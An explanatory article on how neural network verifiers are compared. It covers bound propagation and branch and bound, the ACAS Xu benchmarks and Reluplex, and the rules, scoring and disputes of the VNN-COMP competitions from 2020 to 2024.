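# Comparing Neural Network Verification Tools: The Search for Standard Benchmarks and Common Datasets

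## What a neural network verifier does and what a fair comparison must hold fixed

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored constants called weights, adds further constants, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. During training, a program adjusts the weights step by step until the network gives mostly right outputs on a collection of examples. Developers then usually judge the network by running it on examples kept out of training, but this covers only the inputs they tried. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that the space of possible inputs is effectively infinite. A network that does well on thousands of test images may still misclassify one of them after a change too small for a person to see.

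A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a statement about its behaviour, and tries either to prove that the statement holds for every input in a given set or to find an input that refutes it. More than a dozen verifiers exist, and because of how they work, which one performs best depends heavily on the problems the tester picks.

### The problem and its mirror image

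A verification problem starts from a trained network N, a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs. In the formulation of Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, the task is to prove that

for every x in X, N(x) lies in Y,

or else to give a counterexample. The statement to prove is the property, or specification. One network, one property and one time limit make an instance, and a set of related instances makes a benchmark. This is the vocabulary of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) set it out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

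Verifiers usually work on the mirror image of the problem, the search for a counterexample:

there is an x in X for which N(x) does not lie in Y.

Each statement is the negation of the other, so an answer to one answers both. The verdicts are named for the second, a convention taken from logic solvers. "Sat", for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists and the property fails. "Unsat" means that none exists and the property holds. These are easy to read backwards because "sat" sounds like a good result. A verifier may also return "unknown" or run out of time, and in either case the user doesn't learn whether the property holds.

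For image classifiers, the standard property is local robustness. The network computes one score per class and answers with the class that has the highest score. For an image that the network classifies correctly, X contains every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel, and Y contains every list of scores in which the correct class has the highest score. A common radius is ε = 2/255, which lets each pixel change by up to two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Other properties don't involve images. Collins Aerospace contributed networks to VNN-COMP that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component, and some of the properties require the estimate to stay in an expected range whenever the sensor readings lie in given ranges.

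Most local robustness problems come from two old image datasets. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each has ten classes. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) observes that a "benchmark" in this literature most often means a classifier trained on one of these datasets.

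A sound verifier never declares that a property holds when it does not. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A complete verifier always reaches a correct verdict if it has enough time and memory. If it hits its time limit first, its result is no more informative than that of an incomplete verifier that returns "unknown" immediately. Fast attack programs only search for counterexamples. They can establish sat, but as Brix and colleagues stress, a failed attack does not show that the property holds.

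### Bounds and splits

Most of the networks in this literature use a single nonlinear function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Each ReLU is in one of two phases, passing its input through or blocking it. If the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can decide the property. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases. ReLUs make the verification problem NP-hard, as Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) note in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, so no known algorithm is fast on every case.

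Bound propagation avoids the combinations by giving up exactness. The verifier starts from the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, ranges guaranteed to contain every value the network can produce. The simplest version uses plain intervals, with rules that Albarghouthi (2021) gives in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. The verifier adds two intervals by adding their lower ends and their upper ends, so that [l, u] + [l′, u′] = [l + l′, u + u′]. It negates an interval by negating the ends and swapping them, which turns [l, u] into [−u, −l], and it applies a ReLU to an interval by applying it to both ends. The method is sound because the final interval contains every possible output, so the property holds if that interval lies inside the allowed set. It is incomplete because the interval may be too wide to fit inside the allowed set even when the property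 holds.

Intervals come out too wide because they don't record how two quantities depend on each other. The textbook gives a contrived example of a network that computes x + (−x). The output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, the interval rules add [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and return [−1, 1].

Branch and bound recovers the lost precision. In the general scheme that Bunel and colleagues describe, the verifier splits an undecided problem into parts, either by cutting the range of an input or by fixing one ReLU as active in one part and inactive in the other. It computes bounds for every part, discards the parts in which the bounds rule out a counterexample, and splits the rest again. It also evaluates the network on particular inputs and stops with sat if any output falls outside the allowed set. The procedure can be complete because a network has finitely many ReLUs to fix and the pieces left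 at the end are linear, but its running time can grow exponentially with the depth of the splitting.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output,

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

with inputs in the range [−ε, ε] and the property y < 1.5. The network computes the absolute value of x. It is a one-input relative of the toy problem that Bunel and colleagues use to introduce their methods, in which the two ReLUs receive x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂.

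Both x and −x range over [−ε, ε]. Each ReLU therefore has the interval [0, ε], and the sum has [0, 2ε].

At ε = 0.7 the upper bound is 1.4. That is below 1.5, so the property holds, and the proof took a few additions.

At ε = 1 the upper bound is 2 and the verdict is unknown, although the true maximum is 1. The interval bound is loose because it allows both ReLUs to reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Splitting the input once at x = 0 removes this looseness. On [0, 1] the second ReLU's input is never positive, so it outputs 0 and y is at most 1. By symmetry, the same bound holds on [−1, 0]. Both halves satisfy the property, so the verdict is unsat.

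At ε = 2 the property is false, because the input x = 2 gives y = 2. A verifier that happens to try the end of the range first finds this counterexample in one evaluation.

| ε | Upper bound from simple intervals | True maximum | Simple intervals alone | With splitting and a search for counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | unsat | unsat |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | unknown | unsat, after one split |
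| 2 | 4 | 2 | unknown | sat, at x = 2 |

The property is true for every ε below 1.5, and simple intervals prove it for every ε below 0.75. Suppose a tester uses this network to compare a fast verifier that uses only intervals with a slower one that can also split. At ε = 0.5 both solve the problem, and the fast one looks better. At ε = 1 the fast one cannot solve it. At ε = 2 the property is false, so the quality of the bounds hardly matters and the winner is whichever program looks for counterexamples first. Bunel and colleagues noted that difficulty on larger networks depends on both ε and size, so they assembled test data with a range of ε values on one network.

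The "unknown" at ε = 1 is a weakness of simple intervals, and other forms of bound propagation do not share it. Albarghouthi also gives a tighter rule, which caps the ReLU with a sloping line. If z lies between a negative l and a positive u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −ε and u = ε, the first ReLU is at most (x + ε)/2 and the second at most (−x + ε)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and leaves y ≤ ε. This proves the property for every ε below 1.5, including ε = 1, without any split. Deeper networks are harder to verify this way because the bounds get looser with each layer.

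The survey *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that complete verifiers were the best choice for relatively small models. They were too slow for larger ones, where methods based on linear bounds usually did best. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best performers of 2026 combine the two approaches by running linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search. The trade-off between speed and completeness therefore now depends partly on the time limit. Such a program is in effect an incomplete verifier when it has a few seconds, and it comes closer to a complete one when it has an hour.

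### What has to stay the same

If changing one number in one property can change which tool ranks first, readers can learn little from a table of results without knowing which conditions were the same for every tool.

Verifiers being compared need the same trained weights. A description such as "a seven-layer classifier trained on CIFAR-10" omits the weights, which the verifier analyses, and some training methods specifically aim to make networks easy to verify. One VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark, from the team behind the verifier CORA at the Technical University of Munich, trains a single architecture on three datasets with three methods, two of which are meant to ease verification. Another, from Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, includes two CIFAR-10 classifiers with the CNN-7 architecture, one meant for a radius of 2/255 and the other for 8/255. The verifier α,β-CROWN, with 1,000 seconds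 per image, ran out of time on 658 of 10,000 test images for the first and 134 for the second. Dataset and architecture therefore do not determine how hard a verification problem is, although these figures cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the radius, which also changes.

A fair comparison must also use the same properties, selected in the same way. In a VNN-COMP benchmark of vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, the proposers removed every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample and every image that a basic bound-propagation method could easily verify. The remaining images closely resemble the middle row of the table above. A verifier's success rate on these 100 images per network is therefore not comparable to a rate on 100 images drawn at random.

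File formats can affect a comparison of verifiers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that verifiers analyse a translation of the trained network into ONNX, a common file format for networks, rather than the network as its developer trained it. They read the property from a separate file in the VNN-LIB format. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, the central operation of most image networks, in a single sentence with no mathematical definition, so two verifiers could interpret the same file as slightly different functions. If a verifier cannot read the file at all, the results table may show the same blank as for a failed proof.

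Hardware is hard to equalise. König and colleagues explain that a verifier written for ordinary processors can work on one instance per core, while one written for graphics processors uses the whole card for a single instance. On a 32-core machine, a CPU verifier that takes ten times as long per instance as a GPU verifier could still finish about three times as many instances in a day. VNN-COMP addresses this by offering machines of roughly equal rental cost. The time limit should be considered together with the hardware, and it varies widely: 20 seconds per instance on one VNN-COMP benchmark, up to 480 on another, and 3,600 in the experiments of König and colleagues.

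A fair comparison must also account for settings, since many verifiers have dozens of adjustable parameters. In VNN-COMP, developers may tune these to the benchmarks beforehand, whereas König and colleagues ran every verifier with its default settings, as a user without special knowledge would. Both approaches are reasonable, but tuned results should not be compared directly with untuned ones.

A fair comparison also needs a rule for deciding who is right when verifiers disagree. A sat verdict comes with an input that anyone can run through the network, although rounding errors complicate this check when the output is very close to the limit. An unsat verdict normally comes with no such evidence, and Brix and colleagues concede that the correct answer for VNN-COMP instances is generally known only where somebody has produced a valid counterexample. If a benchmark contains no sat instances,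 a program that always prints "unsat" gets full marks, and nobody can show from the results that it is unsound.

When the correct answers are unknown, testers rely on substitutes such as a majority vote, or the assumption that an instance is robust if no verifier refutes it. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, consider that assumption fragile because recent work has found bugs in verifiers. The choice of rule can decide the outcome. For example, a majority vote penalises the only correct verifier if three answer unsat and a fourth produces a valid counterexample.

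### Metrics

Finally, a fair comparison must fix how to add up the results. The simplest metric is the number of instances solved, which combines two different skills, finding counterexamples and proving safety. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, ACT, from the University of New South Wales, solved 1,558 instances and SuperSimple, from RWTH Aachen, solved 1,551. But ACT's total consists of 759 counterexamples and 799 proofs, and SuperSimple's of 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, so someone who needs proofs of safety would clearly prefer ACT.

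Average running time has a different defect, because an unsolved instance has no running time. One remedy is to count it as taking the full time limit, as König and colleagues did. On one group of MNIST networks, the verifier Marabou solved 1,001 of the 1,913 instances that at least one program could solve, with an average of 1,801 seconds. The 912 failures, counted at 3,600 seconds each, account for about 1,716 of those seconds. On the instances it solved, Marabou took about 160 seconds on average. Halving the time limit would roughly halve the reported average, with no change to the program. The other remedy, averaging only over solved instances, is worse, since a verifier's average improves when it fails on slow instances.

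Very short times are also unreliable because a program can take longer to start than to complete an easy proof. Ladner and colleagues measured start-up times on trivial networks of between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds, depending on the program. The competition corrects for this by subtracting a measured overhead, but Brix and colleagues admit that the subtraction adds noise.

A cactus plot combines the two metrics. Each verifier gets a curve of time against the number of instances solved, with the instances sorted from fastest to slowest. A reader can see which verifier had solved the most instances at any time limit up to the one in the experiment. This is more informative than a single average, but the curve does not show which instances the verifier solved. Two programs that each solve 50 of 100 instances at the same pace have identical curves, even if they solve opposite halves. In the 2022 competition,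 nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, and König and colleagues found that each had solved many instances on which the other failed. A user with both programs could therefore have solved many more instances than either curve shows.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier has proved local robustness at a given radius. It depends on both the network and the verifier, because an image on which the verifier timed out counts the same as one with a counterexample. People who train robust networks nevertheless report it as a quality of the network alone. In Kaulen's figures for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the standard CNN-7 has a certified accuracy of 66.04 percent, with another 6.58 percent of images undecided. A wider version has 60.28 percent, with 14.33 percent undecided. The true share of robust images is therefore between 66.04 and 72.62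 percent for the standard network and between 60.28 and 74.61 percent for the wider one. The standard network leads by almost six points in certified accuracy, but a stronger verifier could reverse the order.

Researchers have had shared test problems since 2020, when VNN-COMP first took place, but they do not yet have a fixed suite with known answers. Ladner and colleagues still list benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year among the ideas for future competitions. Troxell and colleagues offer a generator of instances with proven answers, but each tester can run it differently.

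## ACAS Xu and the private test sets of 2017 to 2020

The first test problems that many verification groups shared came from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes sensor readings about a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft to stay on course or turn. Developers originally stored this advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a new verifier on a prototype of these networks and put the verifier and the experiments online.

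ACAS Xu has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. The five inputs are the distance ρ to the intruder, the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas an image classifier chooses the class with the highest.

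Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. According to property 3, if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the input set is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960,

and for every input in it the scores must satisfy

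y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

A counterexample is an encounter in this region where the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to the scores for all four turns. Testers had previously tried the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover every point in such a region.

### How Reluplex searches

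Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and fixes violated limits one at a time, until all of them hold or one cannot be satisfied along with the rest. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function.

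For the small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1 and the property y < 1.5, Reluplex looks for values with y ≥ 1.5. In simplified form, it starts with everything at 0. This makes y too small, so it raises the two ReLU outputs to 1 and 0.5. Now y is 1.5, but both ReLUs have input 0, so neither output is right. Setting x = 1 repairs the first ReLU. The second then has input −1, so its output must drop to 0, which leaves y at 1 and too small again. After repairing the same ReLU five times, Reluplex splits the problem on that ReLU's phase. Here that has the same effect as the earlier split of the input at x = 0. Since y is at most 1 in both parts, the verdict is unsat.

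Splitting on every one of 300 ReLUs could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of them was often enough, because the resulting limits on the variables settled the phases of the rest. They also warned that their program used floating-point arithmetic. It checked for accumulated rounding error and corrected it, but this did not guarantee soundness.

### From ten days to two minutes

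The running times in the original experiments varied enormously.

| Property | What it requires | Networks | Reluplex verdicts | Total time on solved instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, slow intruder: score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 unsat, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2 | Distant, slow intruder: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 unsat, 35 sat | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 42 unsat | 7.8 hours |
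| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | 42 unsat | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, from the left: "strong right" | 1 | unsat | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | unsat | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | sat | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | unsat | 28 hours |
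| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | unsat | 5.5 hours |

The 166 solved instances took about ten days of computing, and five more never finished. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the system's developers planned to retrain the network.

The table contains 171 network-property pairs, whereas the current benchmark has 186. Some of the original authors later checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which makes 180 instances, and properties 5 to 10 add one each. VNN-COMP uses this version and limits each benchmark to six hours in total, which leaves 116 seconds per instance.

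α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all 186 instances in the 2026 results that Ladner and colleagues report. Each proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. CORA solved 184, and NeuralSAT and nnenum solved 183 each. Nine of the thirteen entrants solved at least 95 percent. So most current verifiers can solve these instances in under two minutes each, while Reluplex took hours or days and did not always finish.

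Faster hardware accounts for an unknown part of this improvement. Most of the 2026 entrants ran on machines with a graphics card, and their developers could also choose settings for problems that had been public for nine years. Graphics cards can't be the whole explanation, because nnenum solved 183 instances on CPUs alone.

Tools were close to solving the whole set well before 2026. In *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), where ACAS Xu did not count towards the score, nnenum solved all 186 instances and α,β-CROWN solved all but one. By 2024 some of the solving times had also become hard to interpret. On about twenty consecutive instances in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), successful runs took between roughly 1 and 28 seconds. One program's times ranged from about 1.5 to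 18 seconds, but another's stayed between 7 and 9, which looks more like the time needed to start the program than a reflection of how difficult the problems were.

ACAS Xu is still useful as a basic test of verification tools, but it no longer distinguishes the best ones from each other. In 2026, SuperSimple solved only 92 instances, and ACT lost points on three because its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

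### Why ACAS Xu could not be the standard

Even the hard ACAS Xu problems covered a narrow part of the field, mainly because the networks have only five inputs. A verifier that splits the input ranges can halve all five and get 2⁵ = 32 smaller boxes. The same step gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes on an MNIST image and 2³⁰⁷² on a colour image from CIFAR-10. A method can therefore do extremely well on ACAS Xu and be useless on images, and a researcher could not tell this from the ACAS Xu results alone.

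The networks also share a single fully connected architecture, with no convolutions. Each has 50 neurons per layer and about 13,000 weights, while the largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGGNET-16, has 138 million parameters. All 45 networks approximate the same lookup table, and four properties account for 180 of the 186 instances. A verifier that happens to suit property 1 can therefore gain up to 45 instances at once, so the benchmark provides much less independent evidence than 186 unrelated instances would.

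Groups that used the same networks still reported different tests. *NNV* (2020), which introduced the verifier of that name, compared several programs in detail on properties 3 and 4. In the original experiments, Reluplex took an average of 11 minutes per network on property 3 and 5 minutes on property 4, compared with 2.7 hours on the instances of property 1 that it solved. The programs still differed widely on these easier properties. For one network and property 4, two approximate methods returned "unknown" within a fifth of a second, while the programs that reached a proof took from 1.13 to 8,629 seconds. But the comparison gave readers little idea of how the same programs would rank on the harder properties.

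### Everyone's own networks

Before Reluplex, groups worked on hardly any of the same problems. Katz and colleagues describe three earlier lines of work, no two of which address quite the same question, so comparing their running times would have been almost meaningless. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella verified networks with at most 20 hidden neurons, replacing the networks' smooth activation functions with piecewise linear approximations. Another group looked for counterexamples to robustness only in neighbourhoods so small that no ReLU changed phase. A third checked a finite grid of points around an input, so its proofs held only if nothing went wrong between the points.

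Katz and colleagues also wrote private tests to compare Reluplex with existing solvers. They picked two of the 45 networks arbitrarily and wrote eight simple properties, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The linear programming solver Gurobi solved three, the logic solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. All eight instances were satisfiable, meaning that a solution existed. The experiment was therefore strong evidence that Reluplex finds solutions faster than general-purpose solvers, but it did not test how they compare at proving that no solution exists.

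The Reluplex paper also tested local robustness on one network, at five arbitrary points and five radii. At one point, Reluplex took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, just over four hours, for 0.1. It proved robustness both times, so a paper's choice of radius could make the same program look fast or very slow.

For images, groups commonly trained their own classifiers on MNIST or CIFAR-10. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the verifier Planet and included an MNIST network among its test cases. The paper reports that Planet was fragile on that network and tended to time out on difficult properties. Readers could not easily tell whether another verifier would have done better on the same network, or whether Planet would have worked on another group's network.

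Brix and colleagues point to another source of bias. Dozens of papers on neural network verification appear every year, and many introduce a new method together with new benchmarks. Their authors may spend more time tuning their own method to those benchmarks than tuning rival methods. This can happen without dishonesty, because authors know their own program's settings best and notice when it performs badly.

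In November 2017, Rudy Bunel and colleagues complained that most groups tested algorithms on their own models and did not compare them with other approaches, so nobody understood the strengths and weaknesses of each. To address this, they collected test cases that others had already released, added a new dataset, and ran methods based on mixed-integer programming, on logic solving and on their own branch and bound. In a later version of the work, they presented this as the first experimental comparison of these algorithms. They also showed that the methods fit into one framework, and they combined parts of several to make new, faster ones. Disagreements between the solvers also exposed bugs in published programs. A group that tests one verifier on private problems is unlikely to find such bugs because it has no other results to compare against.

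For their 2019 survey, Liu and colleagues wrote their own simple implementations of published methods and ran them on a common set of problems. This removed differences in programming language and file format, but the implementations were meant for teaching, so their speeds did not reliably indicate how fast the original programs were.

### The example of program verification

Researchers who verify ordinary software had faced the same difficulty and had built shared resources such as SMT-LIB, a common language and problem library for solvers that decide logical formulas about numbers and other data. All four logic solvers that Katz and colleagues compared read SMT-LIB, so one encoding of a ReLU worked for all of them, with y equal to x if x is at least 0 and equal to 0 otherwise. Gurobi does not read SMT-LIB, so Katz and colleagues had to write a second encoding with two yes-or-no variables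 for every ReLU.

Another is SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers that began in 2012. In *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, Beyer and Strejček report that the latest edition had 36,402 tasks with C programs and 1,731 with Java programs, and evaluated 61 verifiers for C and 11 for Java. The tasks are in a public repository to which anyone can contribute. Each consists of a program, a property and the expected verdict, and teams can challenge tasks they believe are faulty. For some properties, verifiers also produce evidence that a program is correct, and separate validation programs check that evidence.

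Neural network researchers have found the expected verdict hardest to copy. Someone who writes a short C program can often work out whether it is correct, or plant an error on purpose, but nobody can do this by reading thousands of trained weights. Katz and colleagues call manual reasoning about large networks impossible. For most networks, the only way to learn the verdict is to run the verifiers that the benchmark is supposed to test.

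Good properties are also scarcer for neural networks than for programs. SV-COMP needs only six for all its C programs, including that the program terminates and that its signed integers never overflow. These make sense for almost any program. ACAS Xu needed thresholds from an expert, such as a distance of 55,947.691 feet in properties 1 and 2, and even then the intended behaviour was not always clear. When Reluplex found that 35 networks violated property 2, the researchers concluded that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Local robustness does not need an expert, but somebody still has to choose the images and the radius.

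Software verification researchers can also use programs that people wrote for other purposes, such as the Linux device drivers and BusyBox utilities that Beyer and Strejček list among their sources. A neural network verification group can instead train a new network whenever it needs one and shape it to suit its own verifier. The paper on Planet even expresses the hope that verifiers and easier-to-verify architectures will develop together. That is a sensible plan for engineers who want a network with guarantees, but it is a problem for a benchmark, because a fast proof may then be due as much to how the group trained the network as to the verifier.

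## The VNN-COMP competition from 2020 to 2024: shared hardware, rules and scoring

Each spring the participants in VNN-COMP discuss the rules and propose benchmarks, and in the summer the organisers present the results at a research meeting. The rules changed every year, usually because the previous year's results had exposed a problem.

| Year | Teams | Scored benchmarks | Machines | Points for a wrong verdict | Speed bonus | How organisers settled disputes |
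|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 5, without a ranking | each team's own | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 12 | 8 | two rented types | −100 | yes | comparing the tools' answers |
| 2022 | 11 | 12 | several rented types | −100 | yes | checking the counterexample |
| 2023 | 7 | 10 | several rented types | −150 | no | checking the counterexample |
| 2024 | 8 | 12 regular, 8 extended | several rented types | −150 | no | checking the counterexample |

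### 2020: eight teams on their own machines

The organisers called the first edition a "friendly competition" and named no winner. The five benchmarks used ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the largest network had fewer than a million parameters. On average, a team attempted three of the five benchmarks.

Each team ran its own verifier on its own computer and reported the times. Brix and colleagues write in their review of the first three competitions that these computers had 4 to 40 CPUs and 16 to 756 GB of memory, so nobody could compare the results. A tenfold difference in the number of CPUs can easily hide a difference between two algorithms.

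### 2021: rented machines, votes and speed bonuses

In 2021 the organisers ran all the tools themselves, on machines rented from Amazon for about three dollars an hour. A team could choose a machine with 48 virtual processors, 384 GB of memory and no graphics card, or one with 8 virtual processors, 61 GB of memory and a graphics card. The organisers also required the ONNX and VNN-LIB file formats.

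Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) set out the first scoring rule in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*. A correct verdict earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 100. A counterexample that random testing or a simple attack could also find earned only 1 point. This mattered on ACAS Xu, where a random-testing baseline found 28 of the 47 counterexamples.

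The fastest tool on each instance received two extra points, and the second fastest received one. These bonuses had a large effect on scores. On ACAS Xu, nnenum and α,β-CROWN each solved 185 instances, but nnenum scored 1,910 points and α,β-CROWN scored 1,732. On an unscored CIFAR-10 benchmark, OVAL earned 2,209 points and α,β-CROWN earned 1,996, even though OVAL solved 187 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 190.

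Speed bonuses also made the correction for start-up times important. The organisers subtracted each tool's shortest start-up time from all its runs. This put the verifier ERAN at a disadvantage, because it took 7.1 seconds to start with a graphics card and 3.7 seconds without one. By that method, OVAL scored 582.0 points and ERAN 581.1. When the organisers subtracted the right start-up time for each mode, ERAN scored 643.4 and OVAL 581.8. They gave both teams third place.

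Disputed verdicts caused a similar difficulty, because a tool that reported sat did not have to provide its counterexample. The organisers considered deciding which verdict was correct by majority vote or by a method they called "odd-one-out". The second method penalised a tool only if it disagreed with all the others, and ignored the instance if two or more tools gave the minority answer or if only two tools had answered. The choice of method could also affect which tool came third. Bak and colleagues acknowledged that both methods were imperfect.

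### 2022: counterexamples, random instances and automatic runs

The organisers stopped settling disagreements between tools by vote. Instead, a tool that reported sat had to supply an input that violated the property, or it received the penalty. An unsat result still needed no evidence, so the organisers counted it as correct unless another tool produced a valid counterexample.

α,β-CROWN, the eventual winner, received a 100-point penalty under this rule. On one instance about aircraft maintenance, it correctly answered sat but did not save its counterexample to disk. Its developers supplied the counterexample after the scoring, which proved the answer correct, but the penalty stood. The tool scored 84.2 out of 100 on that benchmark.

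In 2021 the organisers installed the tools by hand and often had to debug them with the teams. In 2022 a team could enter the address of its code on a website, which started a rented machine, installed the tool and ran it while the team watched the output. Teams could test as often as they liked on the machine types used in the final evaluation, and a laboratory at ETH Zurich paid for the machines.

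The organisers also required random instances, which they had only encouraged the year before. Developers could still tune their tools to a benchmark in advance, but not to the exact images or input ranges of the final test.

### 2023: a heavier penalty and no speed bonus

The penalty for a wrong verdict rose to 150 points in 2023, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023). Every tool that answered correctly within the time limit now received the same 10 points. Start-up times therefore no longer affected the points directly, but the organisers still extended the time limits to allow for them. Without this extension, some tools could not have competed on instances with short time limits. In 2024, for example, the verifier NNV took 23.5 seconds to start, and one benchmark allowed only 20 seconds per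 instance.

The 2022 results show why a heavier penalty was reasonable. CGDTest, from the University of Waterloo, only searches for counterexamples and so cannot prove a property, yet it answered unsat hundreds of times. Other tools refuted some of these answers, and CGDTest received 41 penalties in all, but it still finished fifth of eleven. On a benchmark of larger image classifiers, it came second, with 95 of its unsat answers counted as correct and three as wrong. The winner of that benchmark, α,β-CROWN, produced only 69 proofs.

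A single penalty could outweigh several correct verdicts. On ACAS Xu in 2023, α,β-CROWN scored 1,700 points with 185 correct verdicts and one penalty, while Marabou scored 1,810 with 181 correct verdicts and no penalty. Under the old penalty, α,β-CROWN would have scored 1,750, still less than Marabou.

Wrong results are penalised only if somebody notices the error. On the 2023 vision transformer benchmark, Marabou reported that all 200 properties held and received the full 100 points, while α,β-CROWN proved 79 and received 39.5. After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou's results on this benchmark were unsound. Marabou had passed the problem to the optimisation program Gurobi, which could report that no counterexample existed when one did. Marabou had come second overall with 594.1 points, ahead of PyRAT with 585.5 and NeuralSAT with 547.0. Without the 100 points from this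 benchmark, it would have come fourth.

### 2024: two tracks and a costly formatting error

By 2024 the benchmarks ranged from small fully connected networks to object detectors and models of power grids, and many tools could not read all of them. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes how the benchmarks were split into two tracks. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participating teams voted for it, and the extended track if it received fewer votes but at least one. Every benchmark received a vote, so each was included in one of the two tracks.

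In the same year, NeuralSAT and CORA wrote some of their results in a slightly different format from the one in the rules, and the scoring program treated these results as wrong. NeuralSAT received 281 penalties and finished last in the regular track with 0 points. After a correction, it had 1,113.1 points and would have been second. The teams had not noticed the error because the organisers ran the scoring program only after the submissions were in. Brix and colleagues planned to run it at submission in future and to give unreadable results 0 points instead of a penalty, depending on the participants' views.

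### The scoring formula

For the rules of 2023 and 2024, let c be the number of correct verdicts that a tool t gives on a benchmark b, and let w be the number of wrong ones. Timeouts, crashes and "unknown" earn nothing. The tool's points are

P(t, b) = 10c − 150w.

The organisers then scale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, count negative totals as 0, and add up the results:

score(t) = Σ over b of 100 · max(P(t, b), 0) / (highest P on b).

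Suppose one tool gives 80 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, and another gives 100 correct and 2 wrong. The first has 800 points and the second has 1000 − 300 = 700, so their benchmark scores are 100 and 87.5. Under the 2022 penalty, ignoring speed bonuses, both would have had 800 points.

Under this formula, a guess that is correct with probability p scores 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, so guessing raises a tool's expected score when p exceeds 150/160, or 93.75 percent. With the earlier penalty, the threshold was 100/110, about 91 percent. The heavier penalty discourages careless guessing, except on benchmarks where almost every property holds or where nobody can find the counterexamples. The organisers counted 97 percent of CGDTest's 98 verdicts on the image classifiers as correct. A tool that answered unsat whenever its search failed would have gained points there under either penalty.

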